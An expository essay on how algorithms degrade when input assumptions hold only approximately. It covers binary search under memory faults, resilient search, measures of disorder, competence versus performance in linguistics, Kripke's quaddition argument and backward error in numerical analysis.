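# Graceful degradation: how algorithms and trained models behave when their input assumptions hold only approximately

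## What does it mean for an algorithm to degrade gracefully?

An algorithm degrades gracefully when a small departure from the conditions its designers assumed makes its results only a little worse. The phrase comes from fault-tolerant engineering, where it describes a machine or network that keeps working at reduced capacity after some parts fail. Engineers call a system brittle when it runs normally up to some limit and then collapses.

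Most theorems about algorithms are conditional. They start with an *assumption*, a property of the input that the proof relies on, such as a list being sorted or measurements being independent. They end with a *guarantee*, a bound on the quality of the output or the resources needed to compute it, which holds whenever the assumption does. A theorem that assumes a sorted list guarantees no more about a list with one entry out of place than about a shuffled one. This is a problem because real lists and measurements very often satisfy the assumptions only approximately, and people run the algorithms on them anyway.

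Extending a guarantee to such inputs requires a *violation size*, a number that measures how far the input is from meeting the assumption. In statistics, it may be the fraction of the data that comes from the wrong source. For decisions based on a forecast, it may be the forecast's error, and for a trained model, the gap between its training data and the data it meets in use. An algorithm's *degradation curve* plots its performance against the violation size. The curve can show performance on the worst input of each violation size or the average one, and the two versions can look very different. An algorithm is *graceful* if its curve stays close to its value at zero violation while the violation is small, and *brittle* if a very small violation can push it to its worst performance. Many algorithms fall somewhere between the two.

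Performance on optimisation problems is usually measured by a ratio. If a program that plans delivery routes returns a route of 30 km on a map where the best route is 20 km, its ratio on that map is 1.5. Its *approximation ratio* is the worst such ratio over all inputs that meet the assumption. The *competitive ratio* is the same quantity for an algorithm that must make decisions before it has seen the whole input, such as a program that assigns a van to each order as it comes in. Its result is still compared with the best solution in hindsight. For maximisation problems, the fraction is inverted so that 1 is still perfect and larger numbers are worse. A graceful route planner's ratio might rise from 1.5 to 1.6 when one road in a hundred breaks the assumption, while a brittle planner's might rise to 50 because of a single road.

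### One bad entry in a sorted list

Binary search is a small example of all this. It looks for a key in a sorted list by reading the middle entry. If the entry equals the key, the search ends. If the entry is larger, the search continues in the left half, and if it is smaller, in the right half, until nothing remains. This takes at most 4 readings for a list of 15 entries and at most 20 for a list of 1,048,575. Linear search, which reads the entries in order, may have to read all of them.

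*Loop invariants* (2012), a collection of correctness arguments for standard algorithms, gives linear and binary search the same guarantee, that the search reports a key as absent only if the list does not contain it. Only binary search needs the list to be sorted, and its proof uses the order in one place. If the key is no larger than the middle entry and the list contains it, then so does the left part, which includes the middle. If the key is larger, it can only be in the right part.

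If the middle entry of the sorted list 1, 2, 3, ..., 15 is changed from 8 to a million, a binary search for 12 reads the million, turns left, reads 4, 6 and 7, and reports that 12 is absent. Searches for every other key from 9 to 15 fail the same way, so one corrupted entry makes seven of the 14 intact entries impossible to find. The keys 1 to 7 can still be found because they are also smaller than a million, so their searches correctly turn left.

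Three more replacements of the same kind hide every remaining intact entry. Replacing 4 as well hides 5, 6 and 7, then replacing 2 hides 3, and replacing 1 leaves nothing to find. The worst-case degradation curve therefore runs from no loss at zero damaged entries to 7 of 14 intact entries lost at one, 10 of 13 at two, 11 of 12 at three and 11 of 11 at four. In the list of 1,048,575 entries, twenty well-chosen replacements, about 0.002 percent of the list, hide every intact entry, which fully meets the definition of brittleness.

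The literature on unreliable memory uses binary search as its stock example for this reason. *Resilient dynamic programming* (Caminiti, Finocchi and colleagues, 2015) notes that one corrupted key can prevent the search from finding a number of intact keys proportional to the length of the list. *Fault Tolerant External Memory Algorithms* (Brodal, Jørgensen and Mølhave) notes that one corruption early in the search can make it end a constant fraction of the list away from the right place. The output doesn't reveal the failure either. *Retrograde Program Analysis* (2010) works through the possible final states of a binary search and concludes that the algorithm cannot detect whether its list is sorted, and that it will sometimes find the key in an unsorted list.

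The average loss is much smaller than the worst case if the damaged entry is equally likely to be in any of the 15 positions. A huge value in a given position hides the entries that the search could have reached by turning right there. That is 7 entries for the middle position, 3 for each of the two positions read next, 1 for each of the four after that, and none for the eight positions at the end of a search. The total is 7 + 6 + 4 = 17, so the average loss is 17/15, or about 1.1 intact entries. For a list of n = 2^d − 1 entries, the average loss is close to d/2 − 1. With 1,048,575 entries, d is 20 and the average loss is about 9 entries, compared with 524,287 in the worst case. The average is small because any one search reads at most 20 entries, and a randomly placed fault is very unlikely to be among them.

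Linear search still finds every intact entry under any of this damage because it doesn't rely on order. But it also can't use order to search faster, even when the list is perfectly sorted, so a flat degradation curve by itself is not a strong reason to choose an algorithm. Mergesort and heapsort, two standard sorting methods, also have nearly flat curves, because their running time is of order n log n regardless of the input's initial order.

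Insertion sort slows down gradually as its input gets further from sorted. It takes the entries one at a time and moves each one left past the larger entries already in place. Call a pair of entries in the wrong relative order an *inversion*. Each move past a larger entry takes one comparison and removes one inversion, and each entry after the first needs at most one more comparison to determine where it stops. The total number of comparisons is therefore at most n − 1 plus the number of inversions. A sorted list of 1,000 entries takes 999 comparisons, the fewest possible, and a list with ten inversions takes at most 1,009. A list in reverse order takes 499,500, but the count gets close to that only when the list is very far from sorted.

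### Search that survives the damage

Most of binary search's brittleness can be removed without giving up its speed. In *Sorting and searching in the presence of memory faults (without redundancy)*, Finocchi and Italiano asked how well one can search and sort when memory is unreliable. In the model that grew out of their work, an adversary may overwrite up to δ memory cells at any time while the algorithm runs, and a corrupted cell looks like any other. Only a small, constant number of cells is safe. Memory errors are also a practical concern. Caminiti and colleagues cite error rates measured on Google's servers that would imply a bit error every three seconds in a cluster of 1,000 computers with 4 gigabytes of memory each.

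No algorithm can always give a fully correct answer under those rules, since the adversary may overwrite the entry that someone is looking for. An algorithm is instead called *resilient* if it is correct on the intact values. A resilient search must find the key if an uncorrupted copy is there, and a resilient sort must put the uncorrupted entries in order, wherever the corrupted ones end up. Brodal and colleagues report that any resilient search must read on the order of log n + δ cells, and that a known algorithm achieves this. The δ term is needed because an algorithm that reads δ cells or fewer may have read only what the adversary wrote.

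Disser and Kratsch (2017), in *Robust and adaptive search*, describe a simple variant of binary search. Before the search turns right, it checks the last place where it turned left, and vice versa. If the second reading contradicts the first, the search backs up a step. Rereading a damaged cell would repeat the error, so the algorithm instead reads the nearest neighbour it has not yet read, which lies on the same side of the key as the original cell unless it is the key itself.

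To find 12 in the same damaged list of 15, the search reads the million in the middle and turns left. It then reads 4, which calls for a right turn. Before turning right, it checks the earlier left turn by reading one of the middle's neighbours, 9. Since 9 is smaller than 12, the left turn looks wrong, and the search backs up to the middle. It reads the other neighbour, 7, which also calls for a right turn. Now that there is no earlier left turn to check, the search moves right and finds 12 on its fifth reading.

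With k damaged entries, this method needs at most 2 log₂ n + 4k readings, because each step in a wrong direction requires a different damaged entry. For a list of about a million entries and k = 20, the bound is 120 readings. The same twenty faults that make plain binary search miss every intact entry therefore raise this method's count to at most six times its ideal 20 readings. A cruder remedy, taking a majority vote of 2k + 1 readings at every step, would need 820 readings and require knowing k beforehand. Disser and Kratsch's method does not require k, as long as the key is in the list.

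Disser and Kratsch also show that the search can take fewer readings on a fault-free list in exchange for more readings per fault. Checking about once every c steps gives a bound of (1 + 1/c) log₂ n + (2c + 2)k readings. For a list of a million items, the bound is about 40 readings plus 4 per fault with c = 1, and about 25 plus 10 per fault with c = 4, so c = 1 has the better bound once there are three or more faults. No algorithm that moves down the list in the manner of binary search avoids the trade-off entirely, because for every fixed c they construct cases that force at least log₂ n + ck readings.

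An algorithm searching n entries can tolerate on the order of log n memory faults before it slows noticeably, and Finocchi, Grandoni and Italiano (2006) reach that figure with a randomised algorithm in *Optimal resilient sorting and searching in the presence of memory faults*. Sorting can tolerate far more faults, but Finocchi and Italiano prove that a comparison-based sort running in time of order n log n can tolerate at most about √(n log n). *Selection in the Presence of Memory Faults* (2012) describes a resilient sort whose running time is of order n log n + αδ, where δ is the number of faults the algorithm is designed to tolerate and α is the number that occur. If all δ faults occur, αδ becomes δ², which overtakes n log n when δ reaches about √(n log n), the same limit. For a million entries, this is about 4,500 faults, ignoring constant factors.

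### How far is a list from sorted?

So far we have measured the size of a violation by counting damaged entries. A list can also be out of order with every entry intact, and then what to count is much less obvious. *Cache-Aware and Cache-Oblivious*, a paper on sorting algorithms that exploit existing order, lists several of the standard measures: the number of inversions, the number of boundaries between ascending stretches, and the largest distance between an entry and its sorted position. Another is the smallest number of entries whose removal leaves the list sorted. A survey by Estivill-Castro and Wood is the usual reference for these and many more.

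The measures disagree badly. Here are three arrangements of the numbers 1 to 1,000:

| List | Removals to sort | Inversions | Largest displacement | Boundaries | Insertion sort, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000, 1, 2, ..., 999 | 1 | 999 | 999 | 1 | 1,998 comparisons |
| 2, 1, 4, 3, ..., 1000, 999 | 500 | 500 | 1 | 500 | 1,499 comparisons |
| 501, ..., 1000, 1, ..., 500 | 500 | 250,000 | 500 | 1 | 250,999 comparisons |

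Whether a list is "nearly sorted" depends on how disorder is measured, and so does whether an algorithm degrades gracefully. The list that begins with 1000 has 999 inversions, but removing one entry leaves it sorted. In the list of swapped pairs, every entry is one place from its sorted position, yet half of them would have to be removed to leave a sorted list. The list with its halves exchanged has one boundary, the fewest an unsorted list can have, even though every entry is 500 places from its sorted position. Insertion sort degrades gracefully as the number of inversions grows. It does not degrade gracefully in the number of boundaries, because it needs a quarter of a million comparisons to sort the list with exchanged halves, which has only one.

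For searching, Disser and Kratsch worked out the best possible degradation curve under more than a dozen measures, and the results range from excellent to useless. If no entry is more than k places from its proper position, an ordinary binary search ends either at the key or between two neighbouring entries, one smaller than the key and one larger. Both entries are at most k places out, and so is the key, so the key lies within 2k places of where the search ended. The algorithm then reads outwards from that point. It goes left if it has met more entries larger than the key than smaller ones, and right otherwise, which saves about a quarter of the readings. The total is log₂(n/k) + 3k, give or take a constant, and no algorithm can do better. In a list of a million entries, this makes about 47 readings for k = 10 and about 310 for k = 100. Reading the whole list does as well only when k approaches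 a third of n.

When disorder is measured by the number of boundaries, a single boundary can force an algorithm to read all n entries. The proof uses a sorted list whose largest entry has been moved to an unknown position, with that entry as the search key. Every other entry is smaller than the key, so reading one rules out only its own position, and an adversary can answer "smaller" n − 1 times before only one position is left. If the key is certain to be in its proper position, the best possible number of readings falls to about √(8nk) for k boundaries. For a million entries and one boundary, that is roughly 2,800 readings, far fewer than a full scan but far more than the 20 that binary search needs on a sorted list.

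Some of the measures are closely related. The total displacement of all entries and the number of inversions never differ by more than a factor of two, so a guarantee in one is also a guarantee in the other, with slightly worse constants. Other measures are not within any constant factor of each other. In the table above, the first list has one boundary and a largest displacement of 999, while the second has 500 boundaries and a largest displacement of 1, and both gaps widen as the lists get longer.

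Which measure to use depends on how the disorder arose. Disser and Kratsch give the example of a register of files. If earlier users put files back in approximately the right place, the largest displacement is small and describes the disorder well. If movers packed the register into boxes and mixed up the boxes, nearly every file is far from its correct place, and the number of block moves needed to restore order is a better description, although its guarantees are weaker. A measure of violation size is useful when it is small on the inputs people actually have and performance depends on it, but it is easy to find measures that meet only one of these conditions.

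### Who chooses the violation?

If one of 15 entries is damaged, binary search fails to find 7 intact entries when an adversary picks the damaged position, and about 1.1 on average when the position is random. The loss therefore depends on how the position is chosen as well as on the size of the violation.

Assuming an adversary is the cautious choice, because the bound then holds for every pattern of damage up to the given size, however likely each pattern is. The bound is pessimistic, though, for faults such as those caused by cosmic rays, which don't target the most harmful positions. Averaging over random damage is less pessimistic, but it requires assuming a probability distribution, and that assumption may also fail. The figure of 1.1 assumes that all 15 positions are equally likely to be damaged. If memory cells wore out with use, the middle entry, which every search reads, would be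 the most likely to fail, and 1.1 would be far too optimistic.

Smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced in 2001, lies between worst-case and average-case analysis. An adversary chooses the input, a small random perturbation alters it, and the analysis measures the highest expected cost the adversary can force. Spielman and Teng wanted to explain why the simplex algorithm, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, takes roughly a linear number of steps on practical problems but exponentially many on specially constructed ones. They proved that for one version of the algorithm, adding a little Gaussian noise to the numbers in the problem makes the expected number of steps polynomial in its size. The bad inputs are so isolated that slight noise is usually enough to move the problem away from them.

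The same exercise works for the damaged list. Suppose an adversary aims at a position and the damage lands with equal chance there or on either neighbour. Aiming at the middle now loses 7/3 intact entries on average. Aiming one place to the side is slightly better for the adversary, because the damage can then also land on position 6 or 10, which adds one more lost entry to the total and raises the average to 8/3, or about 2.7. In the list of 1,048,575 entries, a scatter of up to 1,000 places either way cuts the worst expected loss from 524,287 entries to fewer than 270. This is reassuring only to the extent that the noise is real. Measurements carry noise that nobody controls, but someone who writes directly into the file can put the false entry where it does the most damage.

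An algorithm can defend against such an adversary by making its own random choices. Brodal and colleagues describe a search structure, for the case where faults occur only on disk, that splits the sorted list into 2δ interleaved samples and builds a search tree on each. At each level, the search picks at random which tree to read from, so the adversary, who cannot see these choices, does not know which cells matter. When the search reaches a position, the algorithm checks that at least δ + 1 of the 2δ + 1 entries just to the left are no larger than the key, and that at least δ + 1 of the 2δ + 1 just to the right are larger. Since there are at most δ faults, a passed check means that at least one uncorrupted entry on each side confirms the position. If the check fails, the search starts again. The expected time is of order log n + δ, so maliciously placed faults do about as little harm as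 accidental ones.

### What to ask of the curve

People use "graceful", "robust" and "stable" to describe any of several properties, and an algorithm can have one of these properties without the others.

The mildest requirement is continuity, which means that the loss approaches zero as the violation does. A nonzero count of faults can't shrink below one, so it is natural to measure the fraction of the input that is faulty as the input grows. Binary search doesn't meet this requirement. As the list grows, one damaged entry becomes a negligible fraction of it, but in the worst case the search still loses half the entries.

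Continuity still allows a curve that is very steep at the start. If an algorithm's loss were the square root of the damaged fraction, one bad entry in a million would spoil a thousandth of the output, a thousand times its share. A bounded rate rules this out by requiring the loss to be at most some constant times the violation. Searching with displaced entries satisfies this requirement, with a loss of about three readings per place of displacement, but searching with k boundaries does not, even when the key is in its proper position. In a list of a million entries, the first boundary raises the number of readings from 20 to about 2,800, and three more boundaries double that.

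A function with a bounded rate of change is called Lipschitz continuous, and Liu, Velegkas and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to algorithms on networks in *Pointwise Lipschitz Continuous Graph Algorithms via Proximal Gradient Trajectory Analysis*. One of their examples is matching suppliers to consumers, where each possible pair is weighted by how much the two would gain. If a weight changes a little, the assignment should not change much, because every reassignment costs money. Their algorithm for this problem has an approximation ratio just above 2, and for small enough changes in the weights, the expected change in its output is at most a constant times the total change in the weights. This second guarantee limits how far the output moves, not how much worse it gets. As Liu and colleagues remark, an algorithm that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable but usually bad. Conversely,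 an algorithm may jump between two quite different assignments of nearly equal value and lose almost no quality, though the jump may still matter, depending on what the output is for.

Graceful degradation also concerns what happens when the assumption fails completely. John Langford, a machine-learning researcher, uses the term *fallback analysis* for proving strong results from strong assumptions, moderate results from moderate ones and weak results from weak ones, all for the same algorithm. One of his examples is the cover tree, a data structure for finding the nearest neighbour of a point. It uses memory proportional to the number of points for any set of points, and it answers in logarithmic time if the points satisfy a condition on their dimension. Langford also claims that algorithms with a good fallback analysis are more likely to be useful in practice. This is plausible, though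 he supports it with a couple of examples and no systematic comparison. He says such analyses are rare because theorists like to show that a new algorithm beats the old ones under the same assumptions, and a proof that two known guarantees hold for one algorithm looks like less of an achievement.

A fallback by itself does not make an algorithm degrade gracefully. Suppose a binary search reads the whole list whenever it fails to find a key. It then never misses an intact entry, however bad the damage. But in a million-entry list, as soon as the middle entry goes bad, the number of entries read rises from 20 to a million for half of all keys. Worse, the search reads all million entries for every absent key, even in a perfect list, because a misdirected search and an absent key produce the same result.

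If the number of faulty entries has a known limit, a search can avoid most of the readings otherwise needed to confirm that a key is absent. Disser and Kratsch note that if at most k entries are faulty, an algorithm can compute from k the largest number of readings a successful search could take, and safely report the key as absent after that many. With k = 20 and a million entries, that is 120 readings. With no limit on k, an algorithm generally has to read every entry before it can report the key as absent.

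## How can an ideal that no real system meets be a standard for it?

Counting the failures of binary search was easy because the right answer was clear. A search should find a key that is in the list, even if faulty memory sometimes makes that impossible. For many systems, nobody has specified the right answers. A person who loses track of a long sentence, or a machine that gives a strange result for a large sum, makes an error only relative to an ideal description of what they compute. Their behaviour never fully matches that description, so anyone who uses it as a standard needs a reason to prefer it to a description that fits the behaviour better.

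### Knowing a language and using it

The best-known ideal of this kind comes from linguistics. *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (Chomsky, 1965) describes an ideal speaker-listener who knows the language perfectly and has no memory limits, distractions or slips. Chomsky calls a speaker's knowledge of the language *competence* and its use in actual situations *performance*. A grammar describes competence. Real speech is full of false starts and abandoned plans, so recordings of it are only indirect evidence about the grammar.

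His main example is sentences nested inside other sentences. "The wall that the tapestry covered crumbled" is easy enough to follow. Larkin and Burns (1977), in *Sentence comprehension and memory for embedded structure*, give a version with one more clause: "The wall that the tapestry that the curator viewed covered crumbled." Most people lose track by the end, although the sentence only applies the same rule once more. It means that the curator viewed the tapestry, the tapestry covered the wall, and the wall crumbled.

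Chomsky calls such sentences grammatical but not acceptable, where "acceptable" means natural and immediately understandable. He saw no way to exclude them with a rule of grammar. Limiting how often a rule may apply would not exclude them all, because a sentence can become just as hard to understand when several different rules apply once each.

He explained the difficulty by combining the grammar with a limited memory. A listener has to hold "the wall" and "the tapestry" in mind until their verbs arrive, and each further level of nesting adds another noun to hold. A sentence like "this is the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese" can go on much longer, because the listener can finish each clause before the next starts. The explanation therefore predicts that nesting causes more trouble than length, which matches most people's experience.

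Larkin and Burns measured how fast performance falls. Seventeen students heard nested sentences with two to five clauses and restated each as a set of simple sentences. Other groups heard plain lists and had to pair the first item with the last, the second with the second to last, and so on, which is the matching of nouns to verbs that a nested sentence requires. The average numbers of correct pairs were:

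| Material | 2 pairs | 3 pairs | 4 pairs | 5 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.89 | 2.26 | 1.82 | 1.48 |
| Letters and digits | 1.80 | 2.07 | 1.68 | 1.46 |
| Nouns and verbs | 1.75 | 1.47 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Nested sentences | 1.69 | 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.04 |

Random matching gets one pair right on average at any length, because each of n items has a 1 in n chance of meeting its partner. The students were already close to that level at three clauses. They did about as well on bare lists of nouns and verbs as on full sentences, which suggests that the limit is in their memory, not their grammar. Larkin and Burns also argue that performance declined at a similar rate for all four materials. This is weaker evidence, since the sentence scores could hardly fall any further after the third clause.

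If memory is the obstacle, time and paper should help. They clearly do in arithmetic, where people who know the rules get many sums wrong in their heads but right on paper. The evidence is less clear for nested sentences. Larkin and Burns cite earlier work in which rehearsal time and written aids improved performance "somewhat". Craun and Freedle (1969), in *Observations With Self-Embedded Sentences Using Written Aids NICHD*, found a much larger effect. Many readers who received aids got perfect scores, while readers who didn't scored close to the minimum. But the aids were themselves nested sentences, structured to help readers discover how the harder ones worked. The readers may have learned a construction they didn't fully know before, in which case the experiment changed their competence as well as their working conditions.

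### What a system computes and how

David Marr, who studied vision, made a similar distinction for information processing in general. He proposed four nearly independent levels of description in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), and by 1982 he had settled on three. The top level states what a system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The middle level gives the algorithm and how it represents data, and the bottom level describes the physical device. Marr considered Chomsky's grammar a top-level theory because it specifies the structure of a sentence without specifying how a listener finds it.

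Linear and binary search have the same top-level description and differ at the middle level. Marr also placed sensitivity to slightly inaccurate data at the middle level, as a property that can differ between two algorithms for the same task. The comparison of search methods likewise kept the right answer fixed and varied only the algorithm.

Marr's example of a top-level theory was a cash register. He listed four conditions on the total: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for them in two piles doesn't change the total, and returning an item cancels its price. He wrote that these conditions define addition, but a register that rolls over from 99,999,999 cents to zero, like the mileage counter in an old car, also meets all four. If prices are in whole cents, requiring a one-cent item to raise every total by exactly one cent rules this register out.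 Even a good argument about what a system should compute can allow more than one function.

Pratt, in *The Competence/Performance Dichotomy in Programming* (1977), applied Chomsky's distinction to software. In his scheme, the competence part of a program is a set of facts, and the performance part tells the computer which fact to use when. His facts about the greatest common divisor of two numbers include:

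- gcd(0, x) = x
- gcd(x, y) = gcd(y mod x, x), where y mod x is the remainder when x divides y
- gcd(2x, 2y) = 2 gcd(x, y)
- gcd(2x, 2y + 1) = gcd(x, 2y + 1)
- gcd(x, y) = gcd(x, x + y)

Euclid's algorithm uses only the top two facts and gets gcd(12, 18) = gcd(6, 12) = gcd(0, 6) = 6. Another algorithm halves even numbers and subtracts when both are odd, and gets 2 gcd(6, 9) = 2 gcd(3, 9) = 2 gcd(3, 6) = 2 gcd(3, 3) = 2 gcd(0, 3) = 6. Every step in both applies a true fact, so neither can return a wrong number. Bad instructions in the performance part can only slow the program down or keep it from finishing. Pratt therefore uses "performance" more narrowly than Chomsky did, to cover the order of the steps but not slips such as a multiplication circuit giving a wrong product.

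### The two jobs of a competence model

A competence model is an idealised description of what a system computes. It defines the correct output for every input, so any other output is an error. It also predicts that errors will become rarer as the system gets more memory, time or attention. Without that prediction, anyone could call any system an imperfect version of anything, for example by describing a stopped clock as a calculator with a very high error rate.

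Miller and Chomsky (1963), in *Finitary Models of Language Users*, made the prediction exact for a large class of grammars. They gave a mechanical procedure that builds a finite device from a grammar and a number m. The device can work out the structure of any sentence in which phrases of one type nest inside each other at most m deep. Every sentence has an m large enough for it, though no single m is large enough for all sentences, and raising m doesn't change the grammar. Any structure the device assigns to a sentence is one the grammar allows, but failing to find a structure doesn't show whether the grammar allows the sentence.

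Some ideals serve only one of the two purposes. Cherniak's *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988) examines the assumption that people keep all their beliefs logically consistent. Checking consistency with a truth table takes 2^n rows for n independent beliefs. Cherniak imagines a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. If it had started at the Big Bang, it would have checked fewer than 2 × 10^41 of the more than 3 × 10^41 rows in a table for 138 beliefs. Much faster methods work for many sets of beliefs, but no known method is fast for all of them.

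The stronger assumption that people can tell whether any given statement follows from their beliefs is even less realistic, because Church's theorem shows that no algorithm can always decide this in standard predicate logic, however much time it has.

Consistency can still be a standard in that a contradiction among someone's beliefs is a mistake. But the claim that people would be consistent "with enough resources" is then about resources nobody could have, so it gives little idea of what another hour or sheet of paper would do.

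### Kripke's objection

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a more basic problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He described the book's argument as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes this phrase to explain why many philosophers attribute the argument to neither man alone.

Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. All their past answers fit both addition and *quaddition*, a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Kripke asks what fact about this person makes 125, rather than 5, the right answer to 68 + 57. PhilPapers' *Kripkenstein on Meaning* uses quaddition to introduce this problem.

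He applied the argument to machines as well, where it goes roughly as follows:

1. A machine has finitely many parts and runs for a limited time, so everything it does or would do covers only finitely many inputs.
2. Infinitely many functions fit any finite table of inputs and outputs. They agree on the table and differ outside it.
3. Real machines malfunction, so the function that serves as the standard need not match every entry in the table. This admits even more candidates, including functions that contradict some of the entries.
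4. To decide which entries are malfunctions, one must already know which function the machine is supposed to compute.
5. The machine's behaviour therefore cannot, by itself, determine which function it is computing or which of its outputs are errors.

A calculator that adds whole numbers of up to eight digits displays the sum if it is at most 99,999,999 and the letter E otherwise. It is natural to say that the calculator adds but cannot display larger sums. Its behavior also fits *capped addition*, defined as the sum up to 99,999,999 and E above that. Or perhaps it computes a relative of quaddition that equals the sum up to 99,999,999 and 5 above that, and the E is a failure to display the 5.

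How often the calculator fails depends on which of the three descriptions is the standard. A user can enter 10^16 pairs of numbers, and in just under half of them the sum is too large for the display. If the standard is addition, the calculator fails on all of those pairs. If it is capped addition, the calculator never fails. If it is the function that gives 5, the calculator fails on the same pairs as under addition, but for a different reason. Testing every pair would take about four months at a billion pairs per second, and the results would not show which description is right.

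A broken calculator illustrates premise 3. If a worn contact makes it give 13 for 7 + 5 every time, the machine perfectly computes a function that differs from addition only in that one answer. Nearly everyone would call the 13 an error, but you couldn't tell that it was one from the table of outputs alone.

### Three ways to pick the function

The obvious reply is that the manufacturer built the calculator to add. This reply settles most practical disputes about products with a written specification. The manual specifies correct sums, so an answer of 13 is a fault, and a customer can return the machine.

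But the manual probably also tells the user that E appears when a result is too long. By that specification, E is a correct output, and the calculator performs capped addition without error. The designer presumably chose capped addition because it was the best approximation of addition that would fit on the display. Both addition and capped addition are part of the calculator's purpose, and the number of errors we count depends on which one we use as the standard.

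Kripke's question also applies to the designer, who has considered only finitely many sums. Appealing to the designer's purpose doesn't help with a system that has no designer, such as a child's grammar. It also doesn't help with a language model, because the developers choose the training procedure but not the rule the model ends up following, if it follows one.

Another reply is based on what the machine would do without its limits. Miller and Chomsky compare two devices that behave identically. The first stores the rules of arithmetic but has enough memory for only some calculations, while the second is designed to do only those calculations. If both get more memory, the first can handle new cases without further instruction, but the second has to be redesigned.

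Two eight-digit calculators can be indistinguishable to users but add in different ways. One might run a short program that adds digits from right to left, carrying where needed, until no digits are left. With more memory and a longer display, the same program would add longer numbers. The other might have eight adding circuits in a row, so extending it would require someone to build a ninth and decide what it does. The first calculator is a reasonable candidate for having competence in addition. For the second, "addition of numbers up to eight digits" is at least as good a description as "addition".

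Kripke objects that the extra memory must work properly, and we can't assume the calculator is supposed to add when we say what "properly" means. An upgrade in which every digit after the eighth reads as zero would give wrong sums, but rejecting it for that reason assumes what we wanted to show. This is a fair criticism of careless versions of the reply. However, we can specify the upgrade without mentioning addition, as memory that returns whatever the program stored in it. Kripke can then ask what makes a memory cell a device for returning stored values. This is still some progress, because the question is now about a much simpler part, and the same answer would apply to every program that uses it.

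This reply is harder to defend for errors that don't come from limited memory. If a machine gives a wrong answer at random one time in ten, repeating each sum five times and taking the majority brings the error rate below 1 percent. Repetition doesn't correct the worn contact, which gives 13 every time. Chomsky's ideal speaker makes neither "random" nor "characteristic" errors, and the characteristic ones are the problem. If an error persists despite more time, memory and repetition, its persistence is equally good evidence that the system follows a different rule.

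Christiansen (1994), in *Infinite Languages, Finite Minds*, argues against separating competence from observable performance. He proposes that recurrent neural networks, which are finite, can model how people learn and process language. On this view, there is no unlimited grammar behind the failure on deeply nested sentences, and the failure is a property of the system to be explained. The two positions make different predictions only if someone can relieve the limit without teaching anything new, and it is unclear whether the aids in Craun and Freedle's experiment did this.

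The remaining reply is to compare complete explanations, each of which includes a function and an account of why the machine departs from it. "It adds, and the display holds eight digits" explains both the sums and the E's. An explanation that uses the function that gives 5 must add a mechanism that turns every 5 into an E, and there is no other evidence for that mechanism.

Capped addition is harder to rule out, because for the plus key alone it is as short a description as addition with a display limit. But the multiplication key also stops at 99,999,999. Suppose the same company's ten-digit model stops at 9,999,999,999 for both keys. Addition, multiplication and the display width explain all of this. The capped functions need a separate cap for each key, which leaves the matching caps as a coincidence. Explaining the match by the display width means describing each key as an ideal function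 with a limit again.

The same reasoning supports Chomsky's treatment of nested sentences. People do just as badly on lists of nouns and verbs, which have no grammar to violate, as on sentences with three nested clauses. If English had a rule against three nested clauses, this similarity would be a coincidence.

Kripke rejected appeals to simplicity because simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses only when there is a fact about which one is right, and he was asking whether there is such a fact. Simplicity also depends on vocabulary, since capped addition has a short description in a language with a single word for it. These objections look strong if the aim is to prove that a machine's behaviour contains its own standard. But a useful standard only has to explain the machine's successes and failures together and predict which changes will reduce the failures. "It adds" does this better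 than rival descriptions for most calculators.

This problem hardly arises for textbook algorithms, because a theorem about searching, for example, defines the correct output before anyone runs the program. The standard is a hypothesis that evidence can count against when it is applied to people, or to machines that nobody specified in detail.

### Exact for a nearby input

Numerical analysts know the ideal function but still need to judge machines that almost never compute it exactly. A scientific calculator with eight digits and an exponent displays 98,765,432 + 87,654,321 as 1.8641975 × 10^8, which is 3 less than the true sum of 186,419,753. If every deviation from the ideal were equally a failure, nearly all computer arithmetic on real numbers would fail.

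In the 1950s and 1960s, the British mathematician James Wilkinson made it standard to judge such results by their *backward error* as well as their *forward error*. The forward error is how far the answer is from the correct one. The backward error is the smallest change to the input that would make the answer exactly right. The calculator's result is the exact sum of 98,765,429 and 87,654,321, so a change of 3 in a number near 100 million accounts for the discrepancy. If the inputs are measurements, their own errors are almost certainly larger than that.

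Let f be the ideal function, x the input and y the computed answer. The forward error is the distance from y to f(x). The backward error is the size of the smallest change d for which f(x + d) = y. An algorithm is *backward stable* if its backward error is always about as small as the error from rounding the input.

What a small backward error implies for the answer depends on f. The *condition number* of f at x is the factor by which f magnifies small changes in x, and for small errors

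forward error ≤ condition number × backward error, approximately.

The condition number belongs to the problem, and the backward error measures what the algorithm did.

The equation x² − 2x + 1 = 0 has the single root 1, because the left side is (x − 1)². If we lower the constant by 0.000001, the equation becomes (x − 1)² = 0.000001, and the roots are 0.999 and 1.001. A program that returns these roots for the original equation therefore has a backward error of one millionth, measured in the input, and a forward error of one thousandth, measured in the roots. If the constant came from a measurement accurate to six decimal places, the difference is not a fault in the program, since the data don't determine the roots any more precisely.

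Lowering the constant by e moves the roots by √e, so the change is magnified by a factor of 1/√e, which grows without limit as e shrinks. The problem therefore has no finite condition number at this point, although the ideal function is continuous there. Raising the constant leaves the equation with no real roots. A program that counts the real roots can therefore change its answer from one to two or to none after an arbitrarily small change in the constant, even if its arithmetic is exact.

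In other cases the error clearly comes from the algorithm. The equation x² − 60x + 1 = 0 has a small root of about 0.01667, which barely moves when the coefficients change slightly. A program that uses the quadratic formula and rounds every step to four significant digits computes 3600 − 4 = 3596, takes the square root as 59.97, subtracts this from 60.00 to get 0.03, and halves it to get 0.015, which is about 10 percent too small. The larger root comes out as 60.00, so the product of the two roots is 0.9, when it should equal the constant 1. The computed roots belong to an equation whose constant is about 10 percent off, so the backward error is large too.

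The subtraction made the result inaccurate by cancelling nearly all the accurate digits. A better program computes the larger root in the same way, then divides 1 by it to get the smaller root, because the product of the roots is 1. This gives 1/60.00 = 0.01667, which is correct to all four digits. Both programs approximate the same ideal function and use the same rounding, so the difference in accuracy comes entirely from the algorithm.

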